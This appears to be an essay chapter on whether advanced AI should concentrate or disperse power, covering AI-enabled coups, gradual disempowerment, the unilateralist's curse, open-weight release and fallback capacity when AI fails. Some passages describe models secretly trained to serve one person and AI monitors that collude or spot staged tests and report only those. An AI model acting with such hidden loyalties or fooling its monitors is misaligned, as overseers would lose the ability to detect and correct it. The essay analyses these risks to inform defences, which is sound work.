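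Spreading power leaves everyone with only a little when the power is divided, but not when it is copied. If a country splits its army into ten, each new army has about a tenth of the old one's strength. But if ten people each get a copy of a weapon's design, each has the whole design. Dividing power therefore limits the damage any one actor can do, while copying it lets more actors do the same damage. An AI model can be copied, so the argument for dividing armies and governments doesn't automatically extend to it.

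### Replacing the people rulers need

Even a dictator needs other people's help. In August 1991, officials who tried to take over the Soviet Union wanted elite troops to storm the Russian parliament, but commanders refused, and the coup collapsed within days. If a plot needs 20 commanders and each is 90 percent likely to obey, independently of the others, the chance that all of them obey is 12 percent. In practice, commanders watch one another, so a few early refusals can lead to many more.

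Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this obstacle. If AI systems did the work of soldiers and officials, a leader could order them to obey no one else. A developer could also train a system to secretly serve one person, and the system could then pass this loyalty on to the models it helped to build. Or a small group might have sole access to systems exceptionally good at strategy, hacking or weapons design. The plotters could be heads of state or executives of an AI company.

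No one has yet used AI to carry out a coup, so the argument that it could make coups easier rests on how past coups worked and on what AI may become able to do. AI could also make coups harder. An army could train its systems to refuse unlawful orders, and unlike soldiers, they would have no families for plotters to threaten. But if every system ran the same model, someone who secretly changed that model could remove all the refusals at once. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend checking models for hidden loyalties and giving several parts of government access to the strongest systems.

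### Losing influence without a coup

People could also lose control of society without anybody seizing it, as Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment*. Economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy. But both also depend on human work, which is a reason to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably content. Workers have received about 60 percent of US national income for over a century.

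Kulveit and colleagues use "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue, to show what happens when that dependence weakens. Their governments need less tax from citizens and can use this income to keep the army and the elite loyal. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies might have equally little reason to listen to voters. If AI also did the work of police and soldiers, there would be no officers or troops to refuse an order to fire on protesters. Elections might continue, but they would have less and less influence over what the government does.

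Oil money doesn't always have this effect. Norway has earned a lot from oil and remains a democracy, perhaps because its democratic institutions were already strong when the money arrived. This suggests that the years before AI does most of the work could matter more than the years after.

Having many centres of power does not prevent this kind of decline and may cause it. A company that insists on human decisions may lose customers to a faster rival that lets AI decide, and a country that does the same may fear falling behind its neighbours. A hundred independent governments could all hand over control without wanting to. To avoid that, they might need an agreement and a way to enforce it, which would itself concentrate power.

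In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that such accounts include only the feedback that makes matters worse. They describe a society sliding towards disaster without serious opposition, although people who expect a technology to harm them often organise against it before it arrives. Workers could strike, and voters could elect parties that restrict AI.

This is a good reason to doubt that the decline is inevitable. But opposition works best while people still have something to withhold. A strike by dockworkers can close a port only if the port needs dockworkers. Kulveit and colleagues also expect companies that profit from AI to spend some of their wealth on influencing governments and public opinion. The success of opposition may therefore depend on how early it comes.

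### The unilateralist's curse

One argument against dispersing power is that one person's bad judgement is sometimes enough to harm everyone. In 1859 a wealthy landowner named Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia, expecting them to do little harm. Many other people could have introduced rabbits but hadn't. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

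In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) describe a general pattern behind such cases. If any member of a group can take an action that affects everyone, the most optimistic member decides for all of them. The group will then act too often, even if every member cares only about the common good.

In their model, each member estimates the value of a project with a random error. If the project is harmful and each of N members has a probability p of mistakenly thinking it beneficial, then

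P(someone goes ahead) = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

Suppose the project does one unit of harm and a typical error in judging it (one standard deviation) is also one unit. Each member then has about a 16 percent chance of mistaking it for a good project. With five members, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is 58 percent. The table compares this with other ways of deciding, and with a project that does one unit of good.

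| Who decides among five people | A harmful project goes ahead | A beneficial project goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Any one may act | 58% | 99.99% |
| One chosen person | 16% | 84% |
| The majority | 3% | 97% |
| All must agree | 0.01% | 42% |

Requiring everyone to agree prevents nearly all harmful projects but also blocks most of the good ones. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same curse in reverse, since the most pessimistic member now decides. One of their examples is the United Nations Security Council, where any of five countries can veto a resolution. Poland had a more extreme rule in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, when any member of parliament could end a session and cancel its decisions. The resulting paralysis helped leave the country too weak to stop its neighbours from dividing it among themselves.

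A majority vote does well on both kinds of project, as long as the members' errors are independent. When a vote is impossible, members can demand stronger evidence before acting alone. In one version of the model, two people should each act only if the estimated benefit is more than about half the size of a typical error. With four people, the threshold rises to the size of a typical error.

Scientists have sometimes restrained themselves in this way. In 1974 American biologists agreed to pause certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. They resumed the experiments after a February 1975 conference at Asilomar, California, produced safety guidelines.

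*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, replies that society already discourages people from acting alone, through punishment, loyalty and the wish to fit in. One of its examples is Harriet Tubman, who did good by defying those around her and helping enslaved people escape. Bostrom and colleagues accept that a rule of deferring to the group might have done more harm than good in the past, but add that people may remember successful rebels better than failed ones.

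The two sides are often talking about different kinds of act. Barry Marshall's colleagues might well have voted against his swallowing the bacteria that cause ulcers, but only he fell ill. Releasing an animal that can't be recalled puts everyone else at risk, so the case for asking them first is much stronger. People can still disagree when they are asked. One commenter on the post recommends "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally", which would keep people's judgements independent enough for a vote to be useful.

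### Adding up the risk from many actors

The same formula applies to actors who might cause a disaster by accident or on purpose. Suppose each actor who can make a dangerous virus has a 1 percent chance of releasing it over a decade. With ten actors, the chance of at least one release is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6 percent. With a hundred, it is 63 percent.

These figures assume that the actors' risks are independent and that nobody can stop or contain a release. The table shows what happens if either assumption is wrong.

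| Assumption | Ten actors | A hundred actors |
|---|---|---|
| Independent risks, and nobody can stop a disaster | 9.6% | 63% |
| Half of each actor's risk comes from a cause they all share | 5.4% | 40% |
| All of the risk comes from a shared cause | 1% | 1% |
| Independent risks, and others stop 90% of disasters | 1% | 9.5% |
| Independent risks, and others stop 99% of disasters | 0.1% | 1% |

As with the thousand laboratories that shared one procedure, correlation makes disaster less likely here, because a single accident is enough to cause one.

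The ability to stop disasters matters even more. A hundred actors who can stop 99 percent of one another's disasters are about as safe as a single actor whom nobody can stop. So the dispute over dispersal is partly about how often others could stop a disaster. Neighbours can put out most house fires, but they can do much less about a virus that has infected thousands of people before anybody notices it.

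The calculation also gives every actor the same risk, which is unrealistic. If 99 careful laboratories each have a 0.01 percent chance of a release and one reckless laboratory has a 50 percent chance, the total risk is about 50 percent, nearly all of it from the reckless laboratory. Closing that laboratory would reduce the risk far more than closing half of the others, but somebody has to be able to identify it and have the authority to close it.

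### The vulnerable world hypothesis

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) is about how much authority that might take. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it, and people can't put a drawn ball back.

Nuclear weapons turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. Governments could not have kept such a simple method secret for long or removed all the world's glass and metal.

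Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably prevent small groups from committing crimes, countries can't reliably solve global problems together, and people's motives vary widely. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

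The variety of people's motives matters because only a few people are needed to do great harm. If one person in ten million wanted to destroy a city and could easily do it, the world would have about 800 such people. Police who caught 99 percent of them in time would still miss eight.

Bostrom concludes that a general defence would need constant worldwide surveillance and much stronger global governance. But a government that could watch everyone closely enough to stop those last eight people could also find every journalist's source and every opposition organiser. The measures against a black ball could therefore be used to impose a dictatorship.

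Bostrom does not claim that such a technology exists. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but holds that nobody should be confident it is false. Narrower measures can also protect against particular dangers. For example, a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that laboratories did not need their own machines. This would concentrate control over one dangerous step without restricting most of biology.

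### Releasing powerful models

The arguments for and against dispersal conflict most sharply when a developer considers publishing the weights of a powerful AI model. Publication prevents any one company or government from having sole access, which is one of the conditions Davidson and colleagues fear. It also lets outsiders study the model, and no ruler can switch off every copy.

Publishing an AI model's weights gives other people its capabilities without taking any away from the developer. Users can train away the model's safeguards, and the developer can't take the copies back. If the model could guide a beginner through making a dangerous virus, the number of people able to make one might rise from a few thousand specialists to millions.

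The unilateralist's curse also applies to the decision to publish a model. If five developers have equally capable models and four consider them too dangerous to publish, the fifth can still make the capability available to everyone. In the example with five people, a harmful release would go ahead 58 percent of the time. The best open-weight models are only about three months behind the best closed ones, so one developer's restraint may delay the spread of a capability but won't prevent it.

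A delay can still help if defenders use it well. Three months may be long enough to repair the most widely used programs before attackers get a model that finds the flaws in them, but it is far too short to fit hospitals, schools and offices with equipment that removes viruses from the air. The case for publishing a model is therefore much stronger if it is good at programming but poor at biology than if it is good at both.

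A developer can also spread access without publishing the weights. It could let courts, legislatures, universities and foreign governments use the model on the developer's servers, so that the executive branch and the company's managers were not the only ones able to use it. The developer could still block dangerous requests and correct flaws. But it could also cut off its critics, so this protects against a monopoly only if somebody can force the developer to keep serving them.

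### A singleton and its mistakes

Bostrom's term "singleton" means a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or an AI system, and it could leave most everyday decisions to others.

A singleton could solve problems that separate states cannot. Two rival countries may both want to develop AI more slowly but keep racing because neither trusts the other to slow down. An authority above them could make both slow down and check that they did. It could also close a reckless laboratory anywhere in the world and prevent wars between countries.

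If a singleton, meaning a single power, governed the whole world, its mistakes would be harder to correct because nobody outside it could reveal or resist them. Greece fined John Lykoudis for treating ulcers with antibiotics, but it had no power over Barry Marshall in Australia, who later helped show that bacteria cause many ulcers. A world medical authority that shared Greece's opinion could have stopped both doctors. Outside force has also ended some of the worst governments. Allied armies removed the Nazis from power in 1945, and Vietnam's army drove the Khmer Rouge from Cambodia's capital in 1979. Under a singleton, there would be no foreign army to intervene and no foreign country for refugees to reach.

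A singleton could still divide power internally. A world federation, for example, might have independent courts and let its regions try different policies, which would preserve many of the comparisons that expose mistakes. But if one party took over the courts, the police and the regional governments, there would be no outside power to restore their independence.

Dictatorships have also ended because dictators died and their successors disagreed. Advanced AI could remove this limit and produce lock-in, a state in which values, institutions or a distribution of power become very hard to change. *Beyond Existential Risk* (MacAskill and Assadi, 2026) explains that AI systems could enforce a constitution indefinitely, because they can copy themselves exactly, store backups in many places and check against the originals that their goals have not changed. This redundancy would protect a bad government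 as effectively as a good one.

A short period of power could be enough to start this process. In one of MacAskill and Assadi's examples, a dictator secures ten years in power, uses them to gain another 20, and within that time gets AI that can make the regime permanent. In their judgement, lock-in is at least as likely as extinction this century.

### A world government that removes a 1 percent risk

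Forethought's *Against Maxipok* summarises a thought experiment that MacAskill and Assadi use to compare the two dangers. In it, terrorists may soon be able to kill everyone with biological weapons. If countries form a strong world government, the risk of extinction this century falls from 1 percent to zero. But the government also locks in authoritarian control and reduces cultural and moral diversity, which makes the future 5 percent less valuable for as long as it lasts.

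"Maxipok" is Bostrom's rule of thumb that people who want to do the most good should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. Such a catastrophe is either extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The rule favours the world government. To show what it leaves out, MacAskill and Assadi divide the benefit of an action into two parts:

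Benefit = (P₁ − P₀)V₀ + P₁(V₁ − V₀)

P₀ and P₁ are the chances of avoiding catastrophe without and with the action, and V₀ and V₁ are the corresponding values of the future if humanity avoids it. Suppose a world government raises the chance from 0.99 to 1 but lowers the value of the future from 100 to 95. Its benefit is (1 − 0.99) × 100 + 1 × (95 − 100) = 1 − 5 = −4, where 1 is the value of the extra safety and 5 is the value of the lost freedom and variety.

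The answer depends on the numbers. With a 10 percent risk of extinction, the same government would have a net benefit of 10 − 5, or 5. The two choices are equally good when the risk is 5 percent.

The answer also depends on how long the danger lasts. Suppose the 1 percent risk returns every century, and the government would remove it every time. Humanity would survive an average of 9.47 of the next ten centuries without the government. With it, humanity would survive all ten, but at 95 percent of their value, equivalent to 9.5 centuries at full value. The government is slightly better over a thousand years and much better over longer periods. If countries could create a government that ended when the danger did, they might gain most of the safety and lose much less than 5 percent of the value.

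Putting expiry dates on emergency powers can help keep them from becoming permanent. MacAskill and Assadi similarly recommend requiring governments to renew major international laws and treaties periodically. An expiry date helps only if somebody can enforce it against a government that refuses to leave, so the armed forces and the most powerful AI systems must not all answer to that government.

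### Defensive technology and AI systems that check one another

Some proposals try to make dispersal safer without creating a singleton. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed defensive acceleration, or d/acc, in *My techno-optimism* (2023). It means speeding up technologies that protect people without giving anyone control over them. His examples include cleaner indoor air, better vaccines, more secure software and tools that help people identify false claims.

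In the dangerous virus example, this strategy raises the share of disasters that others can stop, rather than reducing the number of actors. Air filters also can't help a dictator spy on anyone.

The strategy is less certain to work if attack improves faster than defence. A tool that finds flaws in software helps both attackers and defenders, and a new virus can spread much faster than builders can install air filters. Buterin partly accepted this in a 2025 follow-up, where he considered a temporary brake on AI in case legal liability proved too weak. The largest AI computers would need regular approval from several international bodies to keep running, so even this defence of decentralisation includes a central brake, although the bodies would share control of it.

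Another proposal is to have several AI systems watch one another, so that none can gain power unnoticed. Like other backups, the monitors help only if they miss different things, and similar models often make the same mistakes.

Collusion would be worse than a shared mistake, because a monitor could detect a dangerous act and still not report it. If every monitor had been secretly trained to serve the same person, adding more would provide no protection. Developers can test monitors by staging dangerous acts, but a monitor that detected the test might report the staged act but not a real one.

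Using monitors from rival developers and rewarding each for exposing the other would make collusion harder. Giving monitors the power to stop an act but not to start one would also help, much as courts can overturn a government's decision but do not command its army. A monitor that failed or turned against its users could then block useful work, but it could not seize power by itself. People would still need the power to overrule a monitor, and that could become the weak point if only one person held it.

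### Settling other worlds

Settlements in space would be the most extreme form of dispersal. Suppose humanity had ten self-sufficient settlements and each had an independent 10 percent chance of dying out in a given period. The chance of losing all ten in that period would be one in ten billion.

Many dangers to settlements on different planets would be linked. *Space settlement and the time of perils*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's view that disease, war, tyranny and bad values are "correlated across different planets". Ord considers a few risks almost completely correlated, including AI with goals that conflict with humanity's. Adding more settlements would not reduce the risk from a disaster that reached all of them.

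The post replies that some settlers would cut themselves off on purpose. A harmful ideology or computer program can travel by radio, but somebody has to receive it. Even if only a few settlements refused all contact, humanity could survive the loss of most of the others.

This reply works better against dangerous messages than against physical attack. A commenter points out that a spacecraft can already reach Pluto in about ten years, and that settlements on hostile worlds would be easier to destroy than cities on Earth. Another doubts the settlements could survive long without supplies of advanced technology. Ten settlements that all depended on spare parts from Earth would share a single point of failure, even if they never communicated with one another.

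More settlements could also mean more places where a disaster might start. Torres (2018), in *Why we should think twice about colonizing space*, concludes that spreading into space could make human extinction more likely. In Ćirković's summary of the argument, in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, settlers would evolve into different species with different cultures and religions. They would come to fear and fight one another, living in the constant insecurity that the philosopher Thomas Hobbes expected wherever people have no common government.

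Ćirković answers that distance would favour the defenders. An attacking fleet would need years or centuries to arrive, and the defenders could destroy anything worth stealing before it arrived. Attackers who wanted resources could go to one of the billions of undefended stars instead. Weapons that could destroy a whole galaxy, which Torres also feared, would need more energy than 3,000 stars like the Sun would release if all their mass were converted.

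These points make wars of conquest between distant stars seem unlikely. They are less reassuring about attackers who want only to destroy, or about settlements within the solar system, where distances are much smaller. Ćirković also expects future beings to lose the aggressive instincts that humans inherited from evolution, but that is a guess about minds that don't exist yet.

Ćirković objects on moral grounds that an argument against diversity in space would apply on Earth too. If differences between peoples inevitably led to war, governments would have a reason to suppress those differences everywhere. Yet many of the worst crimes in history, such as religious wars and genocides, came from attempts to impose uniformity. This is a strong objection to restricting how people live, but a much weaker one to restricting the weapons they may own, because a government can ban private nuclear bombs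 without telling its citizens what to believe.

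## Keeping the ability to do without AI

A government can ban private nuclear bombs fairly easily because nobody depends on them, but it would find it much harder to switch off an AI system that ran the country's hospitals. Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, so people can lose control without any AI system gaining it. For example, if AI organises a country's food deliveries and then stops working, people go hungry even though the AI has no power over anyone.

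Fallback capacity means the people, skills, records and procedures an organization can still use when its AI stops working. For example, a hospital pharmacy may use AI to check prescriptions for dangerous drug combinations. If the AI fails, the hospital needs pharmacists who can do the check, patient records they can read without the AI, and a rule about who takes over and when. Without those records, even excellent pharmacists can't check a new drug against the others a patient is taking.

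The amount of fallback capacity matters too. Suppose an insurer's AI sorts 10,000 claims a day, and the 20 remaining claims staff can sort 50 each. If the AI stops for five days, a backlog of 45,000 claims builds up. If the AI can sort 12,000 a day when it returns, clearing the backlog takes more than three weeks. But if only a tenth of claims are urgent, the 20 staff can sort every urgent claim on the day it arrives. A small fallback can protect the most important work if somebody has decided in advance what that is.

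### How fallback capacity decays

While the AI works, a team that could do the job without it gets the same results as a team that couldn't, so managers may not notice when a team loses that ability. The British navy once lost a safeguard without noticing. Lemon juice had nearly eliminated scurvy from its ships, but in the 1860s the navy switched to juice from West Indian limes, which contained much less vitamin C. Steamships had shortened voyages so much that sailors usually got fresh food before they could fall ill, which hid the weakness of the new juice. In 1875 a naval expedition took lime juice to the Arctic, and scurvy crippled the expedition.

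Written procedures also stop working as passwords, phone numbers and staff change. If a procedure has a 20 percent chance of becoming unusable each year, testing and repairing it every year keeps the chance that it fails when needed at or below 20 percent. After ten years without testing, that chance is 89 percent (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

More reliable AI can make staff lose more of their skills. If a system fails on 12 days a year, staff get regular practice at working without it and might lose only 5 percent of a day's work each time, or 0.6 days' work a year. If a system fails on only one day in ten years, staff might have forgotten how to do the job by then and lose the whole day's work. The more reliable system is still preferable because the average loss is only 0.1 days' work a year, but its one failure is 20 times as bad as each of the other's failures.

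The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that automation tends to leave people with the hardest cases after depriving them of practice on the easy ones. In 2009 ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France Airbus over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots had not trained to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings. They stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died.

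### Experiments that take the AI away

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when people suddenly lose an AI assistant. In the first experiment, people solved 12 fraction problems, and a randomly chosen group had a sidebar with GPT-5, which had already been given the answers. The assistant was then removed without warning, and everyone got three more problems. Two further experiments used a similar design.

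| Task | People analysed | Solved after losing the AI | Solved by people who never had it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% |
| Fractions, with a test of ability beforehand | 585 | 71% | 77% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% |

People who had lost the AI also skipped more problems, although in the second experiment the difference (10 percent versus 7 percent) could easily be due to chance.

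The gap of 17 percentage points in the first experiment is probably too large. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people who couldn't do fractions could pass this test by copying the AI's answers. Overall, they excluded 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it, so more weak solvers remained in the AI group. They avoided this in the second experiment by testing everyone before the AI appeared, and the gap shrank to six points.

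How people used the AI seemed to matter. In the second experiment, those who mainly asked it for answers later solved 65 percent of the problems, while those who asked for hints or clarifications solved 76 percent, about the same as people without AI. Participants chose how to use it, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, though they had done about equally well on the earlier test.

Less practice is a more likely explanation for the AI users' worse results than forgetting fractions in a quarter of an hour. People without AI had just worked through 11 or 12 problems themselves, while many of those with AI had not. Some AI users may also have lost patience when the help vanished, especially since their pay didn't depend on correct answers. The experiments are therefore better evidence that AI can displace practice than that it destroys established skills. They also don't show how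 long the effect lasts, because the final problems came immediately after the AI was removed. It might fade within hours or build up over years of use.

### Doctors who work with and without AI

Studies of colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, come closer to measuring the loss of an established skill. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021 and then used it only on certain dates. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations in the three months before the introduction, and in 22.4 percent of the 648 examinations they did without AI in the three months after.

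The margin of error for this fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. But Poland suspended its national screening programme at the same time, in January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, the AI researcher Venet Osmani suggested that a heavier workload could explain the result, and doubted that doctors with 27 years' experience would lose a skill in three months. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study did not record how long the doctors spent looking.

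Another reason for doubt is that doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, which is also below the original 28.4 percent. Since AI usually raises detection, the patients or the working conditions may have changed in ways that the statistical adjustments did not account for.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and counted those that found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more.

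| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After it was removed, neither group was clearly better or worse than at the start. But the margin of error is wide, and for the experienced doctors it allows a fall from 28 to about 23 percent. Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection did not decline after AI arrived. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* called that result reassuring, but doctors may improve for other reasons over three years, which could hide a loss of skill.

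The Polish and Norwegian results could both be right. The Polish doctors still used AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Detection may dip while doctors are used to having help and recover once they know it is gone. That would be better news for a hospital that gives up AI permanently than for one that loses it in an outage, when staff are still used to the help.

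### Companies that hire people back

Klarna's customer service got worse after it turned to an AI assistant, and in 2025 the company began recruiting human service staff again. *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants …* (Bussewitz, 2026) reports that Klarna's chief executive admitted the company had gone too far in relying on a chatbot to cut costs. Ford said in June 2026 that it had hired or promoted 350 veteran engineers after AI tools for quality control performed worse than expected. Nobody knows how common such reversals are.

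Both companies could rebuild their capacity because people elsewhere still had the skills. If every carmaker had replaced its quality engineers 20 years earlier, Ford would have found few veterans to hire. Recruitment also takes weeks or months, so it can correct a bad decision but can't keep a service going during an outage.

### When losing a skill does little harm

Most people lack skills that their great-grandparents needed, such as harnessing a horse, and are no worse off. A commentator in The Hospitalist, a medical publication, said that many machines have replaced human skills and that "mostly, we have benefited as a society", but added that no earlier machine could take over attention, creativity and reason.

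The benefits of AI can also far outweigh the loss of skill. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women in which AI-supported breast screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard screening, and cut the work of reading the scans by 44 percent. Suppose that relying on AI made unaided doctors a fifth worse, about the size of the Polish fall, so that they found only 4.0 per 1,000. The programme would find fewer cancers than standard screening only if the AI were unavailable more than about 58 percent of the time.

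That calculation works because delaying a woman's scan by a day rarely harms her. An emergency call centre can't postpone its calls, so even a short outage could kill people if nobody there could judge which callers needed an ambulance first. Losing a skill does little harm if the work can wait, or if there is a substitute that won't fail at the same time. A person whose calculator breaks can borrow another, whereas ships that rely on satellite navigation can all lose it at once. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching navigation by the stars in the 2000s and resumed in 2015, partly because an enemy might disable the satellites.

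The skill must also not be needed for anything else. Long division may be useless to an accountant with a calculator but still help a child to learn algebra. Doctors may need to recognise a tumour themselves to notice when the AI has missed one. Sánchez cites experiments in which doctors' accuracy fell sharply when the AI's suggestions were wrong. In such work, people need the skill every day to catch the AI's errors, not just during an outage.

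Finally, somebody has to be able to revive the skill in time. A country needs very few people who can make a horse's harness, because they could teach others if engines disappeared. It needs many more who can run a power grid by hand, because there would be no time to train others after the control system failed.

### Practising without AI, and with its help

Organisations can keep skills alive by switching the AI off from time to time, as the Polish centres did for their trial. Managers can then also see whether performance is slipping. The loss in detection can be small. In one trial that Sánchez describes, AI raised adenoma detection from 40.4 to 54.8 percent. If a hospital with those results worked without AI on one day in 20, its average detection rate would fall by about 0.7 percentage points. Some patients would still have adenomas missed as a result, so practice on recordings of old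 examinations would be better where it works equally well.

AI can make practice cheaper and more varied, for example by playing a different caller in every exercise at an emergency call centre or inventing a new combination of faults for each power-grid drill. But just working alongside AI is not reliable training, since the inexperienced doctors in Norway showed no clear lasting gain. Liu and colleagues cite a study by Bastani and colleagues in which school students who practised mathematics with GPT-4 later did worse without it, though a version designed as a tutor reduced the harm.

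Software can also test the backup, for instance by checking every night that the emergency records open and the phone numbers still work. After a failure, AI can help engineers find and fix the fault, which shortens the time people have to manage alone. The repair tool needs its own computers, and preferably a different model, because it is useless if it runs on the system that failed.

### Adaptation as public policy

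Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, apply similar thinking to whole societies. Most efforts to prevent serious harm from advanced AI try to control what the systems can do or who can use them. Bernardi and colleagues argue that this gets harder as a given system becomes cheaper to build and more people can afford it. Such controls can also block good uses, as when restricting knowledge about viruses hinders medical researchers. They therefore recommend more adaptation, meaning changes elsewhere in society that reduce the harm from whatever AI exists. Climate policy has a similar division between cutting emissions and building sea walls.

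Adaptation can prevent a dangerous use of AI, stop that use from causing harm, or limit the damage afterwards. Bernardi and colleagues call these avoidance, defence and remedy.

| Danger | Avoidance | Defence | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faked recordings mislead voters | Make election interference a crime | Help voters and websites recognise fakes | Investigate and, in extreme cases, rerun the election |
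| Terrorists use AI to attack the power grid | Cooperate across borders to catch them | Use AI to find and repair flaws first | Keep backup power in hospitals and practise restarting the grid |
| AI makes major decisions without real oversight | Limit automation until the system has proved trustworthy | Require human approval and audits | Remove the AI from its position |

Fallback capacity is mainly a remedy, but some of the other measures also depend on it. A government can remove an AI system from a tax office only if people can still collect taxes without it. Requiring a person to approve each decision offers little protection if that person can no longer tell a good decision from a bad one.

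Bernardi and colleagues use "resilience" to mean a society's capacity to keep adapting by identifying risks, choosing and carrying out responses, and measuring whether they work. Countries have often adapted slowly. Governments took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood, and AI changes much faster than cigarettes did.

Measurement is the weakest part so far. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that many measures for building resilience to AI are "at an early stage of development or lack systematic evaluation". It also describes known spending on these measures as small compared with investment in AI, which in 2024 included $33.9 billion of private money for generative AI alone. Developers have limited reason to pay for resilience because they bear only part of the losses when their systems cause harm.

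Measures that haven't been evaluated may still work. Hospitals have tested backup generators for decades, and a generator works the same way whether a storm or an AI-assisted attack cuts the power. Newer measures, such as teaching the public to recognise faked videos, are more uncertain because the fakes keep improving.

### What 386 experts expected

In *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age*, Anderson and Rainie (2026) asked technology experts how people would cope with a much larger role for AI. Their centre at Elon University, Imagining the Digital Future, invited more than 4,000 people between December 2025 and February 2026, and 386 answered at least part of the survey.

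Of these, 82 percent expected AI to play a significantly larger role in daily life and key social systems within ten years. 56 percent expected that by then AI would influence, guide or control most or nearly all human activities and decisions. On how resilient people would be at that point, 45 percent answered only a little or not at all, while about half answered somewhat to very resilient. Many who wrote longer answers wanted institutions to take the lead instead of leaving each person to adapt alone. Suggestions included reserving some areas of work for humans and having independent safety audits before companies release AI systems.

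These percentages describe the people who replied, not experts in general. If only a quarter of 4,000 invited experts were pessimistic about resilience, but 17 percent of the pessimists replied and only 7 percent of the others did, 170 of the 380 replies would be pessimistic. That is 45 percent, the same share as in the survey. Knowing a lot about technology also doesn't make someone good at predicting how societies respond to shocks.

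The written answers are more useful than the percentages because they suggest dangers and remedies to investigate. But the number of people who raise a concern is weak evidence of its importance. About a quarter of the essay writers who were asked said they had some help from a language model, and Anderson and Rainie used language models to help identify themes, so some of the agreement may come from shared tools.

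### Seed vaults, food reserves and refuges

Some backups are meant for disasters that disrupt civilisation. The Svalbard Global Seed Vault, which Norway opened on an Arctic island in 2008, holds spare copies of seeds from collections around the world. Scientists made the first withdrawal in 2015, after the Syrian war cut them off from their collection near Aleppo. They planted the seeds in Lebanon and Morocco and later sent fresh seeds back to Svalbard. The vault worked because people elsewhere still had the land, equipment and knowledge to grow the seeds.

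Food reserves give people time to respond. The world stores three to four months' supply of cereals, which could cover a bad harvest if countries shared it. It would not last through the years of weak sunlight that could follow a nuclear war or an enormous volcanic eruption.

Seth Baum, David Denkenberger and Jacob Haqq-Misra argued in 2015 that isolated refuges could keep enough people alive to rebuild civilisation after many kinds of catastrophe. Islands have already served as refuges from disease. During the 1918 influenza pandemic, American Samoa kept infected ships away and had no influenza deaths, while nearby Western Samoa let one dock and lost about a fifth of its people.

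In 2020, Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson compared island nations as refuges from an extreme pandemic and ranked Australia, New Zealand and Iceland highest. In a later study of disasters that block sunlight, they found all three could probably still feed themselves. But New Zealand's energy supply was precarious and it could not make many essential parts, so without trade its society might break down even with enough food.

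| Backup | Helps with | Does little against |
|---|---|---|
| Seed vault | The loss of a seed collection or crop variety | Hunger this year, since seeds need time to grow |
| Food reserve | A failed harvest or a few months without trade | Several years of weak sunlight |
| Island that can close its borders | A pandemic | A long loss of imported fuel, medicines and spare parts |
| Stocked underground shelter | Radiation or infection that fades within months | Dangers that outlast its supplies |

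Refuges offer less protection against the gravest dangers from AI. A hostile AI system might look for survivors, which a virus can't do. If people lost influence gradually, islanders would get no warning to close their borders. A worldwide dictatorship could rule the refuges too.

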